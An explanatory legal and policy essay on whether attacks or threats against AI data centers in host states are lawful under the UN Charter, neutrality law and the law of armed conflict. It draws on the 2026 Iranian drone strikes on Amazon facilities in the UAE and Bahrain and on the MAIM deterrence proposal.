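# AI data centers in third countries: neutrality, host-state consent and deterrence

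## What is a third-country data center, and which law applies to it?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. The largest train and run frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day. Firms have begun to build these large data centers outside their home countries. In May 2025, for example, President Donald Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a think-tank paper with funding from Google.org, securing power and a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, while Gulf states offer cheap energy, permissive siting rules and money from their sovereign wealth funds.

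A data center of this kind also concentrates a lot of value in one place, and an attacker can take the whole cluster offline by disabling its transformers or cooling. If the attacker's opponent has put the data center in a third country, the attack hits that country, as happened when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026.

Suppose a firm from state A trains a frontier model in a data center in state H. State B, a rival of A, fears what the model will be able to do, or objects to the work the same servers do for A's armed forces. B announces that it will destroy the data center unless the work stops. H has no dispute with B. H is the host state, the state where the data center is located. It is also a third country, because it is neither the state making the threat nor the state whose AI project or military the threat is meant to stop.

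### Who does what in the building

It would be natural to call the facility "A's data center", but the phrase runs together five roles that may fall to different states or firms:

- The host is the state with authority over the territory. Its officials may have legal power to make a company disclose data or change how it runs the site.
- The owner holds title to the halls and the machines.
- The operator runs them from day to day and decides which customers get computing time.
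- The user sends in the workloads, meaning computing jobs such as training a model, answering queries or storing data.
- The chip supplier provides the specialised processors, often under export conditions that its own government sets.

H's sovereign wealth fund could own the data halls while a cloud company from A operates them. The users might include A's model developer, A's defence ministry and a bank in H, and the chips might come from a fourth state. B's grievance is then with one or two of the users, but its missile would hit H's territory, destroy the fund's property and cut off the bank's access to computing.

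For some legal purposes, the nationality of a data center's owner hardly matters. The Czech government took that view in a 2024 position collected in *Neutrality*, a page in an online guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. In the Czech view, computing infrastructure in a neutral state keeps its neutral character whoever owns it, so long as the warring parties do not use it to wage their war. B therefore learns little from knowing who owns the data center and needs to know what workloads it runs, which is much harder to see from outside.

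A firm also does not act for A merely because it comes from A. The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001), a copy of the text that the UN's International Law Commission adopted that year, set out the general rule. Under Article 8, private conduct becomes an act of the state when the people concerned act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Private conduct can also become an act of the state in other ways, for instance when the state gives a company governmental powers or later adopts the company's conduct as its own. A commercial training run would normally meet none of these conditions, but a run that A's defence ministry ordered and supervised might meet one.

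### Four bodies of law

The law on the use of force determines whether B may strike. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another's territory or political independence. The International Court of Justice (1996), in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, set out the Charter's exceptions: a state may defend itself or another state if an armed attack occurs, and the Security Council may take military measures. An armed attack is a use of force grave enough to give its victim the right of self-defence. The defender's response must be necessary and proportionate to the attack, and the defender must report it to the Security Council immediately. Because the prohibition protects every state, B would need a legal justification for firing missiles into H even if it had a complete legal case against A.

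If A and B go to war and H stays out, the law of neutrality governs what H and the belligerents, A and B, owe each other. H must refuse them certain kinds of help, and they must keep the war out of H's territory.

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, governs whether and how B's forces may attack this particular building. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises the main rules in its guide *Frequently Asked Questions*. Attackers may aim only at military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to that advantage. They must also take all feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing a method of attack that spares civilians.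 To apply these rules to a data center that serves an air force and a hospital from the same racks, attackers would need to know a good deal about what runs where.

The law of state responsibility determines when a state is responsible for a wrongful act, including the act of helping another state commit one. The International Law Commission's commentary on its articles, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), calls these "secondary rules". They determine when a breach of some other rule counts as H's breach and what follows from it, not whether H may host a data center. Under Article 16, a state that assists another state's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it had committed the act itself. Moynihan (2016) gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which raised the question of whether states outside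 the coalition broke international law by letting the invading forces through their airspace or territory. H would face a similar question if A used servers in H to plan an unlawful invasion and H's government knew it.

Because these laws have different tests, an act can be lawful under one and unlawful under another. If A attacks B, B may lawfully use force in self-defence, but it would still violate the law of armed conflict by destroying a data center in A that holds only payroll and hospital records. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that force that is proportionate under the law of self-defence must also meet the requirements of the law of armed conflict.

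A lawful attack can also take place in an illegal war. If B starts an unprovoked war and destroys a hall that A's air force uses only to select targets, at night and with no civilians nearby, the attack may comply with every rule on targeting even though B's war is illegal. The ICRC insists on judging the legality of the war and the conduct of the fighting separately, because the protections of humanitarian law apply to all belligerents whatever the justice of their cause. If those protections depended on who was in the right, each side would claim to be the victim and feel free to ignore them.

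If the same air-force hall were in H, it would contribute just as much to A's war, so the case for calling it a military objective would be just as good. But because H is outside the war, B would face a separate legal obstacle to attacking the hall on H's territory.

The tests can also give different results for H. Suppose B is the aggressor and H's government lends A computing power for its defence. H has probably incurred no responsibility under Article 16 for assisting a wrong, because lawful self-defence by A is not a wrong. On a strict reading of neutrality law, however, H has breached a duty it owes to B. That breach alone would not allow B to act against the data center without restriction. According to the CCDCOE page, any forceful measure against infrastructure in a neutral state must also conform to the UN Charter and the customary law on the use of force.

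### The bargain of neutrality

The law of neutrality took shape mainly in the nineteenth century, under the influence of American policy and the permanent neutrality of Switzerland and Belgium. The two 1907 Hague conventions on neutrality, Convention V on war on land and Convention XIII on war at sea, largely restated existing law, according to the historical note in Refworld's *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907).

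Neutrality law centres on an exchange of duties between the belligerents, A and B, and the neutral host state, H. Article 1 of the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (ICRC, 1907) makes neutral territory inviolable, so A and B may not fight in H or march troops and munitions across it. H must abstain from helping either side militarily. In *Optional but not qualified*, Schmid (2025) places this prohibition at the core of neutrality law and applies it both to supplying war material and to making territory available to a belligerent. H must also be impartial. The Dutch government has applied this duty to computing by saying that a neutral may not deny one belligerent access to its IT systems while leaving them open to the other. H must also prevent the belligerents from using its territory in ways the convention forbids. If H resists such a violation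 by force, Article 10 prevents the violator from treating the resistance as a hostile act.

The everyday meaning of neutrality is much broader than this. H's government may consider B a threat, and H's newspapers may regularly say so, without breaching H's legal duties as a neutral.

Under Article 20, the convention applies only between states that have joined it, and only if every belligerent has joined. Much therefore depends on customary law, the rules that bind states because they follow them out of a sense of legal duty. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1996 that the principle of neutrality applies to every international armed conflict, whatever the weapons, subject to the UN Charter. But it described the principle as applying "whatever its content", which left open exactly what custom requires of a state like H.

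Lawyers disagree about whether H has to accept the duties of neutrality. Before the UN Charter, a state was largely free to join a war or stay out. Article 2(4) removed the free choice to fight, and some writers conclude that the duty to treat both sides alike ended too, since it seems perverse to make H treat the victim of aggression the same way as the aggressor. One version of this view makes neutrality optional, and Tang (2026), in *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective*, counts Schmid among its supporters. The United States is among the supporters of another version, "qualified neutrality" or non-belligerency, which allows a state to help the victim without becoming a party to the conflict.

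Tang rejects both. The Charter forbids states to enter most wars but offers little guidance on how much help short of fighting they may give, and Tang argues that neutrality law supplies the missing rules. On this account, every outside state has neutral duties, whatever it thinks of the two sides, unless its Charter duties take precedence or a recognised legal excuse applies. The argument seems strongest where the Security Council has not identified an aggressor, because each outside state would otherwise act on its own judgment of who the aggressor is. It seems weaker where the aggression is plain and the Council cannot act. The answer determines whether H commits a breach or makes a permissible choice when it lends computers to a wronged A.

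### When neutrality begins

Neither side of that dispute helps B with a peacetime complaint, because neutrality law applies only once an international armed conflict exists. Under the test in the ICRC guide, one begins as soon as a state uses armed force against another, and a border skirmish or the capture of a single soldier may be enough. The force must be deliberate and must come from a state or people acting on its behalf. ICRC's *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* describes armed conflict as a state of fact that does not depend on declaration or recognition, so B could not avoid the rules by calling its bombing a police action.

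A threat is not yet armed force, however blunt it may be. While B only threatens, H is not a neutral in the legal sense and has no neutral duties to breach. B may dislike H's decision to host A's firm, but it cannot call that decision a violation of neutrality. The law that does apply is the Charter's ban on threats of force, along with state responsibility. Those two bodies of law apply in peace and war alike, whereas the other two depend on who is fighting whom:

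| Situation | Law of neutrality | Law of armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| B threatens the facility in H; nobody is fighting | Does not apply | Rules on attacks do not yet apply |
| A and B are at war; H stays out | Applies; H is neutral | Applies between A and B |
| A and B are at peace; B bombs the facility in H | Does not make H a neutral, since H is a party to the new conflict | Applies between B and H |
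| A and B are at war; B bombs the facility in H | Protects H at the moment of attack; H's own neutral duties may then lapse | Applies between A and B and between B and H |

In the third row, B bombs the facility when no war is under way, so the law of neutrality does not protect H. H still has its rights under the Charter, including self-defence if the bombing amounts to an armed attack. On the last row, Austria's published position, which CCDCOE reproduces, is that a neutral's obligations end once the neutral itself suffers an armed attack.

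### Deterrence and MAIM

Deterrence means discouraging an act by convincing whoever is considering it that it will fail or do them more harm than good. It works only if the other side believes B's threat, so B has a reason to prepare visibly for a strike even if it hopes never to carry one out.

The best-known application of this idea to AI is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They define it as a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. They argue that a state that builds a vastly superior AI endangers its rivals if it controls the system and everyone if it loses control, so rivals will act before the project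 is finished. Their ladder of possible actions starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data or quietly degrade a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes are likely unnecessary because the lower rungs can do so much damage, but they keep such strikes as an option.

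The rungs differ in method and severity, and none is specific to data centers in a third country. That location matters greatly to B because, under the ICRC test, firing a missile at A's project in H would start an international armed conflict with H, which may have no frontier AI project of its own.

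## What happened to data centers in the Gulf in 2026?

In 2026 Iran attacked data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain while it was at war with the United States and Israel. The data centers belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents computing power and storage to firms and governments.

The war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel struck Iran. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and against Gulf states that host US military bases, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

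### The strikes of 1 March

On 1 March, Amazon Web Services (AWS) said on its status page that "objects" had struck a data center in the UAE and caused sparks and a fire, as Khaleej Times reported in *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026). AWS did not blame drones until the afternoon of 2 March, US Pacific time, in a post quoted in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). It said that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there.

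AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from putting out the fires, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026). AWS owns the buildings, so its account confirms the damage independently of Iran's claims.

Other reports of damage are less well supported. Iran said it had also targeted Microsoft facilities, but Microsoft denied any hits or outages, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, mentions damage to a UAE facility of the British operator Pure DC but gives no date or cause.

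### What stopped working

AWS divides its cloud into regions and each region into availability zones. A zone consists of one or more buildings, and AWS keeps the zones apart so that a single accident should disable only one. A customer with copies of its data and software in two zones can keep operating when one fails.

On 1 March the strikes crippled two of the UAE region's three zones and one zone in Bahrain. Customers who kept copies only in those two UAE zones had no working copy left in the country. Abuwasel lists outages at three banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank), the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake, and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem. Many of the exposed businesses had no real presence in the Middle East and had not known that their workloads ran through the region.

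It is not clear how long each bank or app was down. AWS warned from the start that its recovery would be "prolonged", as Bloomberg reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*.

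Some customers could not easily follow that advice. Governments increasingly require certain public-sector data to stay within their borders, and firms that want government contracts may have to keep their own data there too. Abuwasel warned in March that backups kept in the same region to meet these requirements could be permanently lost, and that moving data abroad in an emergency might break the law.

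### Bahrain goes offline

After the March strike, AWS began advising its Bahrain customers to move their workloads elsewhere, and most did. In April a second zone failed and the whole Bahrain region became unavailable.

There is fairly good evidence that Iran caused the April damage. SMEX reports that Iranian attacks in March and April further damaged AWS facilities in Bahrain, and EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, also reports that a second Bahrain site was damaged in April. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain. Bahrain's Interior Ministry reported a fire at a company's facility after what it called an Iranian attack. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* gives no date for either statement, but places the IRGC's claim a few days after Iran threatened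 US companies in the Gulf. That would fit a list of target companies that the IRGC published in late March.

A ceasefire in April stopped the main fighting. The two sides reached a 14-point agreement in June, but it soon broke down after Iran fired on tankers it accused of violating the terms, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. On 21 July the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, TechSpot reported in *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

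The July claim is harder to check than the March one because the AWS region had been offline since April, so a new hit would not have caused an outage that outsiders could notice. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a republished CNN article, treats the July strike as fact and says that satellite images showed extensive damage to the AWS facility, but it does not separate July's damage from earlier damage. Amazon declined to comment. Iran probably fired on the site again in July, but no independent source has confirmed the IRGC's claim that the site was "destroyed".

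The CNN article also dates the "initial" attack on the Bahrain site to 30 April, which cannot be right because AWS had already reported drone damage there on 2 March. The date may come from the AWS status page, which TechSpot found was last publicly updated before the July strike on 30 April.

### What Amazon could not recover

In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS told customers that it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the three UAE zones (mec1-az2). The damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what AWS designs its services to withstand. The company had tried every option for recovering data that customers had not moved out before the region failed, but none worked.

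AWS could not restore data that customers held only in mec1-az2 or only in the Bahrain region, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A customer with a copy in Frankfurt would have lost only some time and perhaps its most recent changes. AWS was still working to recover resources in the other two UAE zones, which the Reuters report also calls "affected", so the disruption had apparently reached all three zones by then.

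AWS said it was replacing equipment in the UAE and would report on progress "in the coming months". For Bahrain, it promised another update in early 2027. In late October, EnterpriseAM was still citing the September notice as the company's latest statement on restoration.

### Strikes on data centers in Iran

Data centers in Iran also came under attack, but much less is known about those strikes. SMEX cites civil-society reports that US and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the IRGC. The CNN article in Egypt Independent mentions only one strike, by the United States, and calls it a response to Iran's attacks on its neighbours' data centers. The two accounts may describe some of the same strikes. Neither gives a date, so it is hard to check CNN's claim that Iran struck first.

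Because Iran was itself a belligerent, these strikes raised no question of neutrality.

### The Security Council's response

The UN Security Council responded to the attacks on the Gulf states within two weeks, adopting Resolution 2817 on 11 March by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Bahrain led the drafting and 135 other states co-sponsored the text, according to The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026). A rival Russian draft calling for a general ceasefire failed, with four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions. Iran's ambassador rejected the resolution and cited more than 1,348 civilian deaths since the war began.

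The UN Security Council, in *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, condemned Iran's attacks on the territory of Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, and determined that they breached international law. It called them "armed attacks", the term on which the UN Charter's right of self-defence depends, and affirmed that right in response to them. It also demanded that Iran stop threatening its neighbours.

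The resolution mentions neither data centers nor the US and Israeli strikes that began the war. In the preamble, the Council deplores the deliberate targeting of civilian objects and lists airports, energy installations, objects needed for food production and "critical civilian infrastructure". A bank's cloud provider could well come under the last phrase, but the Council did not say so or make any finding about whether the AWS sites also served a military. The resolution is therefore good evidence of how the Council saw Iran's attacks on these states as a whole, but much weaker evidence about any particular building.

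### Iran's reasons for the attacks

Iranian officials and media gave several reasons for attacking or threatening technology firms between March and July. Fars and Tasnim, mentioned below, are news agencies close to the IRGC.

| When | Who spoke | Target | Stated reason | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 9 March | Fars | AWS site in Bahrain | To identify how such centers support the enemy's military and intelligence work | Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* |
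| About 11 March | Tasnim | Around 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle | The firms had supplied technology to Israel's military, and the war was becoming an "infrastructure war" | SMEX |
| By 12 March | IRGC and state media | AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain | The US military uses AI systems hosted on AWS | Abuwasel |
| Late March | IRGC | 18 companies, including US technology giants and the UAE's G42 | Complicity with the United States and Israel | EnterpriseAM |
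| 21 July | IRGC | AWS site in Bahrain | Retaliation over Darkhovin, a nuclear power site in Iran | TechSpot |
| 21 July | Iranian post on Telegram | AWS site in Bahrain | Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence | Egypt Independent |

Fars said that Iran struck the Bahrain site to find out what it did for the US military. If so, Iran did not yet know whether the site had any military role. The wording may be a poor translation, and Fars may have meant that the strike would expose a role Iran already assumed. Fars also called the attack deliberate, whereas AWS reported a strike near its Bahrain facility and no direct hit. A drone could have missed its target, or Fars could have described an unintended near miss as deliberate afterwards.

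Some evidence supports the claim about military workloads, but it concerns the company as a whole rather than particular data centers. The US military runs some of its computing on AWS. Kahn recounts reports from several news organisations that the military used Claude, an AI model from the US firm Anthropic that runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran. Amazon also shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

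But Amazon has data centers all over the world, and none of this shows that the buildings Iran hit were running military workloads. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and Kahn reported that outsiders did not know whether the attacks had disrupted any US military computing. Iran has published nothing that would settle the matter. The public record therefore supports the claim that Amazon works for the US military, but not the claim that the military was using these sites. Whether such use would make the sites lawful targets is a separate legal question.

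The target lists were even less tied to what particular buildings did. Egypt Independent describes a list of 29 regional technology sites that the IRGC published early in the war, with Amazon among the owners. This is probably the list of "around 30" that SMEX attributes to Tasnim, although SMEX does not mention Amazon. According to Tasnim, a firm's sites were legitimate targets because the firm had supplied Israel's military, regardless of what each site did. The late-March list added G42, an Emirati company, so Iran was now threatening one of the host state's own firms as well as foreign firms operating there.

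The two explanations for the July strike are politically compatible, since a government can retaliate against a target that it also considers military. But they are separate claims, because whether Amazon's servers helped US intelligence does not depend on what happened at Darkhovin.

The CNN article offers a simpler explanation, which Iran's early statements left out. It describes the attacks as part of a strategy of responding to military strength with economic damage, since cheap drones could harm an industry that both the Gulf states and the United States value. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that from Iran's side an Amazon building "might as well have an American flag painted all over it".

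### The threats since October

By autumn Iranian officials were making the economic argument openly. On 18 October Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, addressed the hosts directly in an English post on X. He advised governments, funds and firms in the region to give no finance, equity, land or energy to any AI or data company "aiding invasions or killing children", and warned that those who did would "face our enforcement". AhlulBayt News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional governments against aiding AI firms* reproduces the wording.

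A host state provides land and energy, so Ghalibaf's warning would cover even a government that had only leased a site and connected it to the grid, with no say in which workloads ran there. He also announced a forthcoming "Persian Gulf Data Authority". EnterpriseAM took this to be a body for punishing states that cooperate with the firms, but Ghalibaf gave no details of its structure, powers or starting date. Gooya News' *قالیباف به کشورهای خلیج فارس* (2026), a Persian-language report, points out that he named no company and did not explain what "enforcement" meant.

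In early November, Iran said it had no quarrel with the Gulf states but would respond if anyone used their territory or military facilities against it, according to Gulf News' *US/Israel-Iran War* (2026). Later that month, Iranian drones attacked a US air base in Kuwait and naval facilities in Bahrain, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 264*, which mentions no data center among the targets.

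On 30 November, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that if the United States resumed the war, Iran could strike the data centers American companies were building in the region. He predicted that such strikes would cause an economic crisis in the United States worse than that of 1929. He named no sites and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack, according to IBTimes UK.

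His prediction looks far-fetched. According to a Romanian summary, Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, about half a dozen analysts consulted by CNN expected sustained attacks to seriously harm Gulf economies but not to bring down the American one. The threat itself is more credible, since Iran has already hit data centers and the six Gulf monarchies have about 115 of them.

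Rezaei's threat also does not fit the reasons Iran gave in March. A data center under construction is not running workloads for anyone, so Iran cannot justify striking it by citing current US military use. Iran could cite how the building might be used later, but Rezaei spoke of American wealth.

### How far the case bears on frontier AI

The Gulf attacks are the best evidence of what happens when a belligerent hits foreign-owned computing in a host state, but they are a poor test of MAIM. The damaged sites were commercial cloud facilities that served banks, shops and government offices, and there is no public sign that any of them was training a frontier model. Iran objected to the US military's use of existing models and did not ask anyone to stop training a frontier model. The first strikes also came a day into a war, so they are little evidence of whether a peacetime threat would have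 changed what Amazon built or what the UAE allowed.

The lessons for a frontier training cluster are mostly about physical damage and repair. A few drones disabled several buildings at once, and Amazon, despite its resources, had still not repaired them half a year later.

Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, is the closest match in the region to the kind of facility that would be a target under MAIM. Its first 200 megawatts were due in the last quarter of 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. Rezaei's threat against American data centers under construction could well include it. If Iran carried out that threat, its purpose would differ from that of an attack under MAIM, since Rezaei's condition was a new American attack on Iran and was unrelated to how powerful the AI might become.

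## Does hosting a belligerent's computing breach neutrality?

Neutrality law is narrower than the threat Ghalibaf made in October against any government in the region that gave land or energy to an AI company helping Iran's enemies. Suppose A and B are at war, H is not, and A's armed forces use a data center in H. Whether H has breached its duties depends mostly on what the computers do for A, how much H knows about it, and whether H's government supplies the computing or lets a company sell it.

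### The 1907 rules

The treaties deal with telegraphs, arms dealers and warships. Article 3 of Hague Convention V, in the ICRC's published text, forbids belligerents to set up a wireless station or "other apparatus" in a neutral host state to communicate with their forces. It also forbids them to use a purely military station that they built there before the war and never opened to public messages.

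The exception for public messages matters for cloud computing, but it covers only installations that existed when the war began. If A's army sets up a server room in H a month into the war to pass orders to its units, renting spare capacity to the public probably won't make the room lawful. A commercial data center from before the war is in a much better legal position because it has public customers and a company built it, whereas Article 3 restricts what the belligerents themselves build.

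Cordey and Kohler (2021) point out in *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace*, an ETH Zurich report, that the words "other apparatus" can cover computer networks without any analogy to wireless. They also note a possible loophole, because the article mentions forces on land and sea but not in the air or space.

Under Article 5, H must not allow such violations on its territory. Articles 7 and 8 limit this duty. Under Article 7, H need not prevent the export or transport of arms, or of anything else useful to an army, for either side. Under Article 8, it need not restrict the belligerents' use of telegraph and telephone cables or wireless equipment. H may impose restrictions, but Article 9 requires it to apply them to both belligerents and to see that private owners of cables and wireless equipment do the same.

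A rule that applies equally to all belligerents can still favour one side. In 1914 the United States, then neutral, banned coded wireless messages from its territory. The ban applied to everyone, but as Cordey and Kohler explain, it helped Britain, which could still send secret messages by cable.

A cloud company from A might sell computing in H to A's armed forces while A's sanctions law stops it from selling any to B. If Article 9 applies to data centers, H would have to make the company treat both belligerents alike, which it could not do without breaking A's law. H could reply that neutrals may usually keep trading with each side as they did before the war, even if that trade was unequal. But the textbook passage Tang quotes for this practice makes an exception for extreme imbalances that give one belligerent no chance to trade, and a cloud that B can never use looks like such an imbalance.

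H's own government faces a stricter rule. Article 6 of Hague Convention XIII forbids a neutral state to supply a belligerent, directly or indirectly, with warships, ammunition or "war material of any kind whatever". The convention concerns naval war, but Tang argues that the duty applies on land too, partly because its Article 1 protects neutral territory as well as neutral waters.

### Telegraph line, munitions factory or military base?

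The comparison with a public telegraph line is the most favourable to H, because under Article 8 H would not have to restrict A's use of the data center. At the 1907 conference a delegate, Colonel Borel, explained that the article dealt with cables and equipment whose operation "has the character of a public service". That description arguably fits a cloud that any paying customer can use, but it does not fit data halls that a company reserves for A's defence ministry.

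The comparison is also weaker because a data center can produce new information from the data A sends. A telegraph company delivered the sender's own words, while a data center can turn hours of drone video into a list of coordinates.

If the comparison fails, H loses a clear permission but is not automatically in breach. The Swiss delegation noted in 1907 that Articles 6 to 9 were clarifications and not a complete list, so the omission of an activity does not imply that it is forbidden. H's duties would then depend on the more general rules about supplying belligerents and letting them use neutral territory.

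A munitions factory resembles a data center more closely in that both transform what goes into them. A private factory in H may sell shells to A, and Article 7 does not oblige H to stop the sale, but H's government may not sell the shells itself. On this analogy, whether H breaches neutrality depends almost entirely on whether the seller is a private company or the state. But Article 7 is about export and transport. Shells leave H before anyone fires them, whereas a data center that supports A's air campaign operates in H during the campaign, so part of the operation takes place on neutral territory.

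The 1907 rules let neutral states allow private arms exports, but made an exception for warships. Under Article 8 of Convention XIII, H must use the means at its disposal to stop anyone from fitting out or arming a ship in its jurisdiction if it has reason to believe that the ship will fight a state with which H is at peace. H could therefore let a private firm export naval guns, but had to try to stop it from sending out a ship ready for battle. If a company in H trained an AI agent to attack B's networks autonomously, the agent would resemble the ship more than the guns. Article 8 covers only vessels, however, so it does not bind H here.

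If the data center is like a military base, H must close it to A. In a 2005 judgment on the Iraq war, Germany's Federal Administrative Court took a broad view of this kind of help. Tang reports that the court treated Germany as neutral and found that it had not done enough to keep its territory out of the war effort. Germany had permitted American and British military flights, troop movements and weapons transports. The court looked at the practical effect of this help on military operations and did not excuse it as merely logistical.

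Computing can have at least as much practical effect as a refuelling stop. But a base has A's soldiers in it and A's officers in command, while a rented server may hold nothing of A's except encrypted data. H also cannot count workloads from outside the building, as it could count aircraft at a base.

### The Tallinn Manual and national positions

The most detailed attempt to fit the Hague rules to computers is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), which a group of experts wrote at the invitation of CCDCOE. Its neutrality rules use the phrase "belligerent rights", which broadly means the acts of war that a belligerent may carry out against its enemy. Applied to H, they provide that:

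- A and B may not exercise belligerent rights by cyber means against infrastructure in H (Rule 150).
- They may not exercise them from H's territory either (Rule 151).
- H may not knowingly allow them to do so from infrastructure on its territory or under its exclusive control (Rule 152).
- If H fails to end such conduct, the injured belligerent may take the steps needed to counter it (Rule 153), though the law on the use of force limits those steps.
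- H may not plead neutrality to avoid measures that the Security Council has ordered under Chapter VII of the UN Charter (Rule 154).

The manual is not a treaty. Antonopoulos (2022), in *Non-Participation in Armed Conflict*, calls it soft law and observes that the few states whose military manuals cover cyber warfare do not generally follow it.

According to Cordey and Kohler, most of the experts agreed that belligerents may use an openly accessible public network such as the Internet for military purposes without violating neutrality. They disagreed about cyberattacks that pass through a neutral state. The majority treated a cyber weapon as a munition, which Article 2 of Convention V bars from neutral territory, and thought H must stop the transmission if it knows about it and can stop it. A minority thought Article 8 exempts anything sent over communication lines.

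The United States and France agree with the minority. The US Defense Department's manual applies Article 8 even to data that causes destruction in a belligerent state, as long as it causes none in the neutral state. France argues that neutrality law forbids only the physical passage of troops and convoys.

This permissive view helps H less than it seems to, because it concerns data in transit, whereas a data center processes A's data. France is one of the stricter states on that kind of use. Its position, which CCDCOE reproduces, is that a neutral state must prevent belligerents from using any digital infrastructure on its territory, except networks that they use for communication. The Czech Republic also requires a neutral to keep belligerents from using infrastructure on its territory for military purposes, with an exception for the open Internet. Costa Rica limits the duty to "hostile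 purposes". Switzerland emphasises the duty to keep belligerents off networks that the neutral's own military controls, which would exclude most commercial clouds. Israel doubts that the rule on inviolable territory applies in cyberspace.

These positions use broad words such as "infrastructure" and "installations", and do not settle whether A is using an installation in H when it rents computing time from a company there. Cordey and Kohler counted only six states that had published a view on neutrality in cyberspace by late 2021, and knew of no public case of a state applying the rules.

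### Four workloads

A data center can host a public service on one rack and a belligerent's targeting software on the next, so it makes more sense to classify the workloads than the building. We assume for now that a private company operates the data center.

**Public chatbot queries.** A's soldiers use a public chatbot that happens to run in H. This is the workload most like a telegraph line. The chatbot writes new text instead of carrying a message, but it is open to everyone, and H could hardly identify the soldiers' questions without reading everyone else's. H almost certainly does not breach neutrality by letting the service continue.

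**Stored intercepts.** A's signals-intelligence agency keeps recordings of B's telephone calls in H. The national positions differ on this case. On the Czech view, H must end the storage once it knows of it, because the purpose is military. The French rule suggests the same result, because keeping an archive is not communication. On the Swiss view, H has a much weaker duty or none, as long as H's military does not control the servers. Costa Rica's test is hard to apply because it is unclear whether storing recordings is a hostile use or only preparation for one.

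H would be in a far worse position if its own government gave A intelligence about B. In the First World War, two Swiss colonels regularly passed daily intelligence briefings to the Central Powers, and a Swiss military court found that this breached neutrality, according to Tang.

Something close to the storage case happened in Europe. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the Gulf strikes, Israel's signals-intelligence Unit 8200 reportedly used Microsoft's Azure cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and run an OpenAI language model. According to press reports in 2025, a smaller part of the data was in Ireland. Microsoft cut off the unit's access that autumn.

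Just Security discusses the case as an example of how much armed forces rely on commercial clouds, and does not connect it with Dutch neutrality. It is not clear that any government complained on that ground. A complaint would first have had to show that neutrality law applied, because that law covers only armed conflicts between states and lawyers disagree about whether the war in Gaza is one. The Dutch government said in 2019 that it "can" protect its neutrality by impeding belligerents' use of systems on its soil, which sounds more like a power than a duty. The company cut off the service by its own decision. If the Dutch government had ordered the cut-off during a war between states, and Article 9 applied, it would have had to refuse the same service to Israel's enemy.

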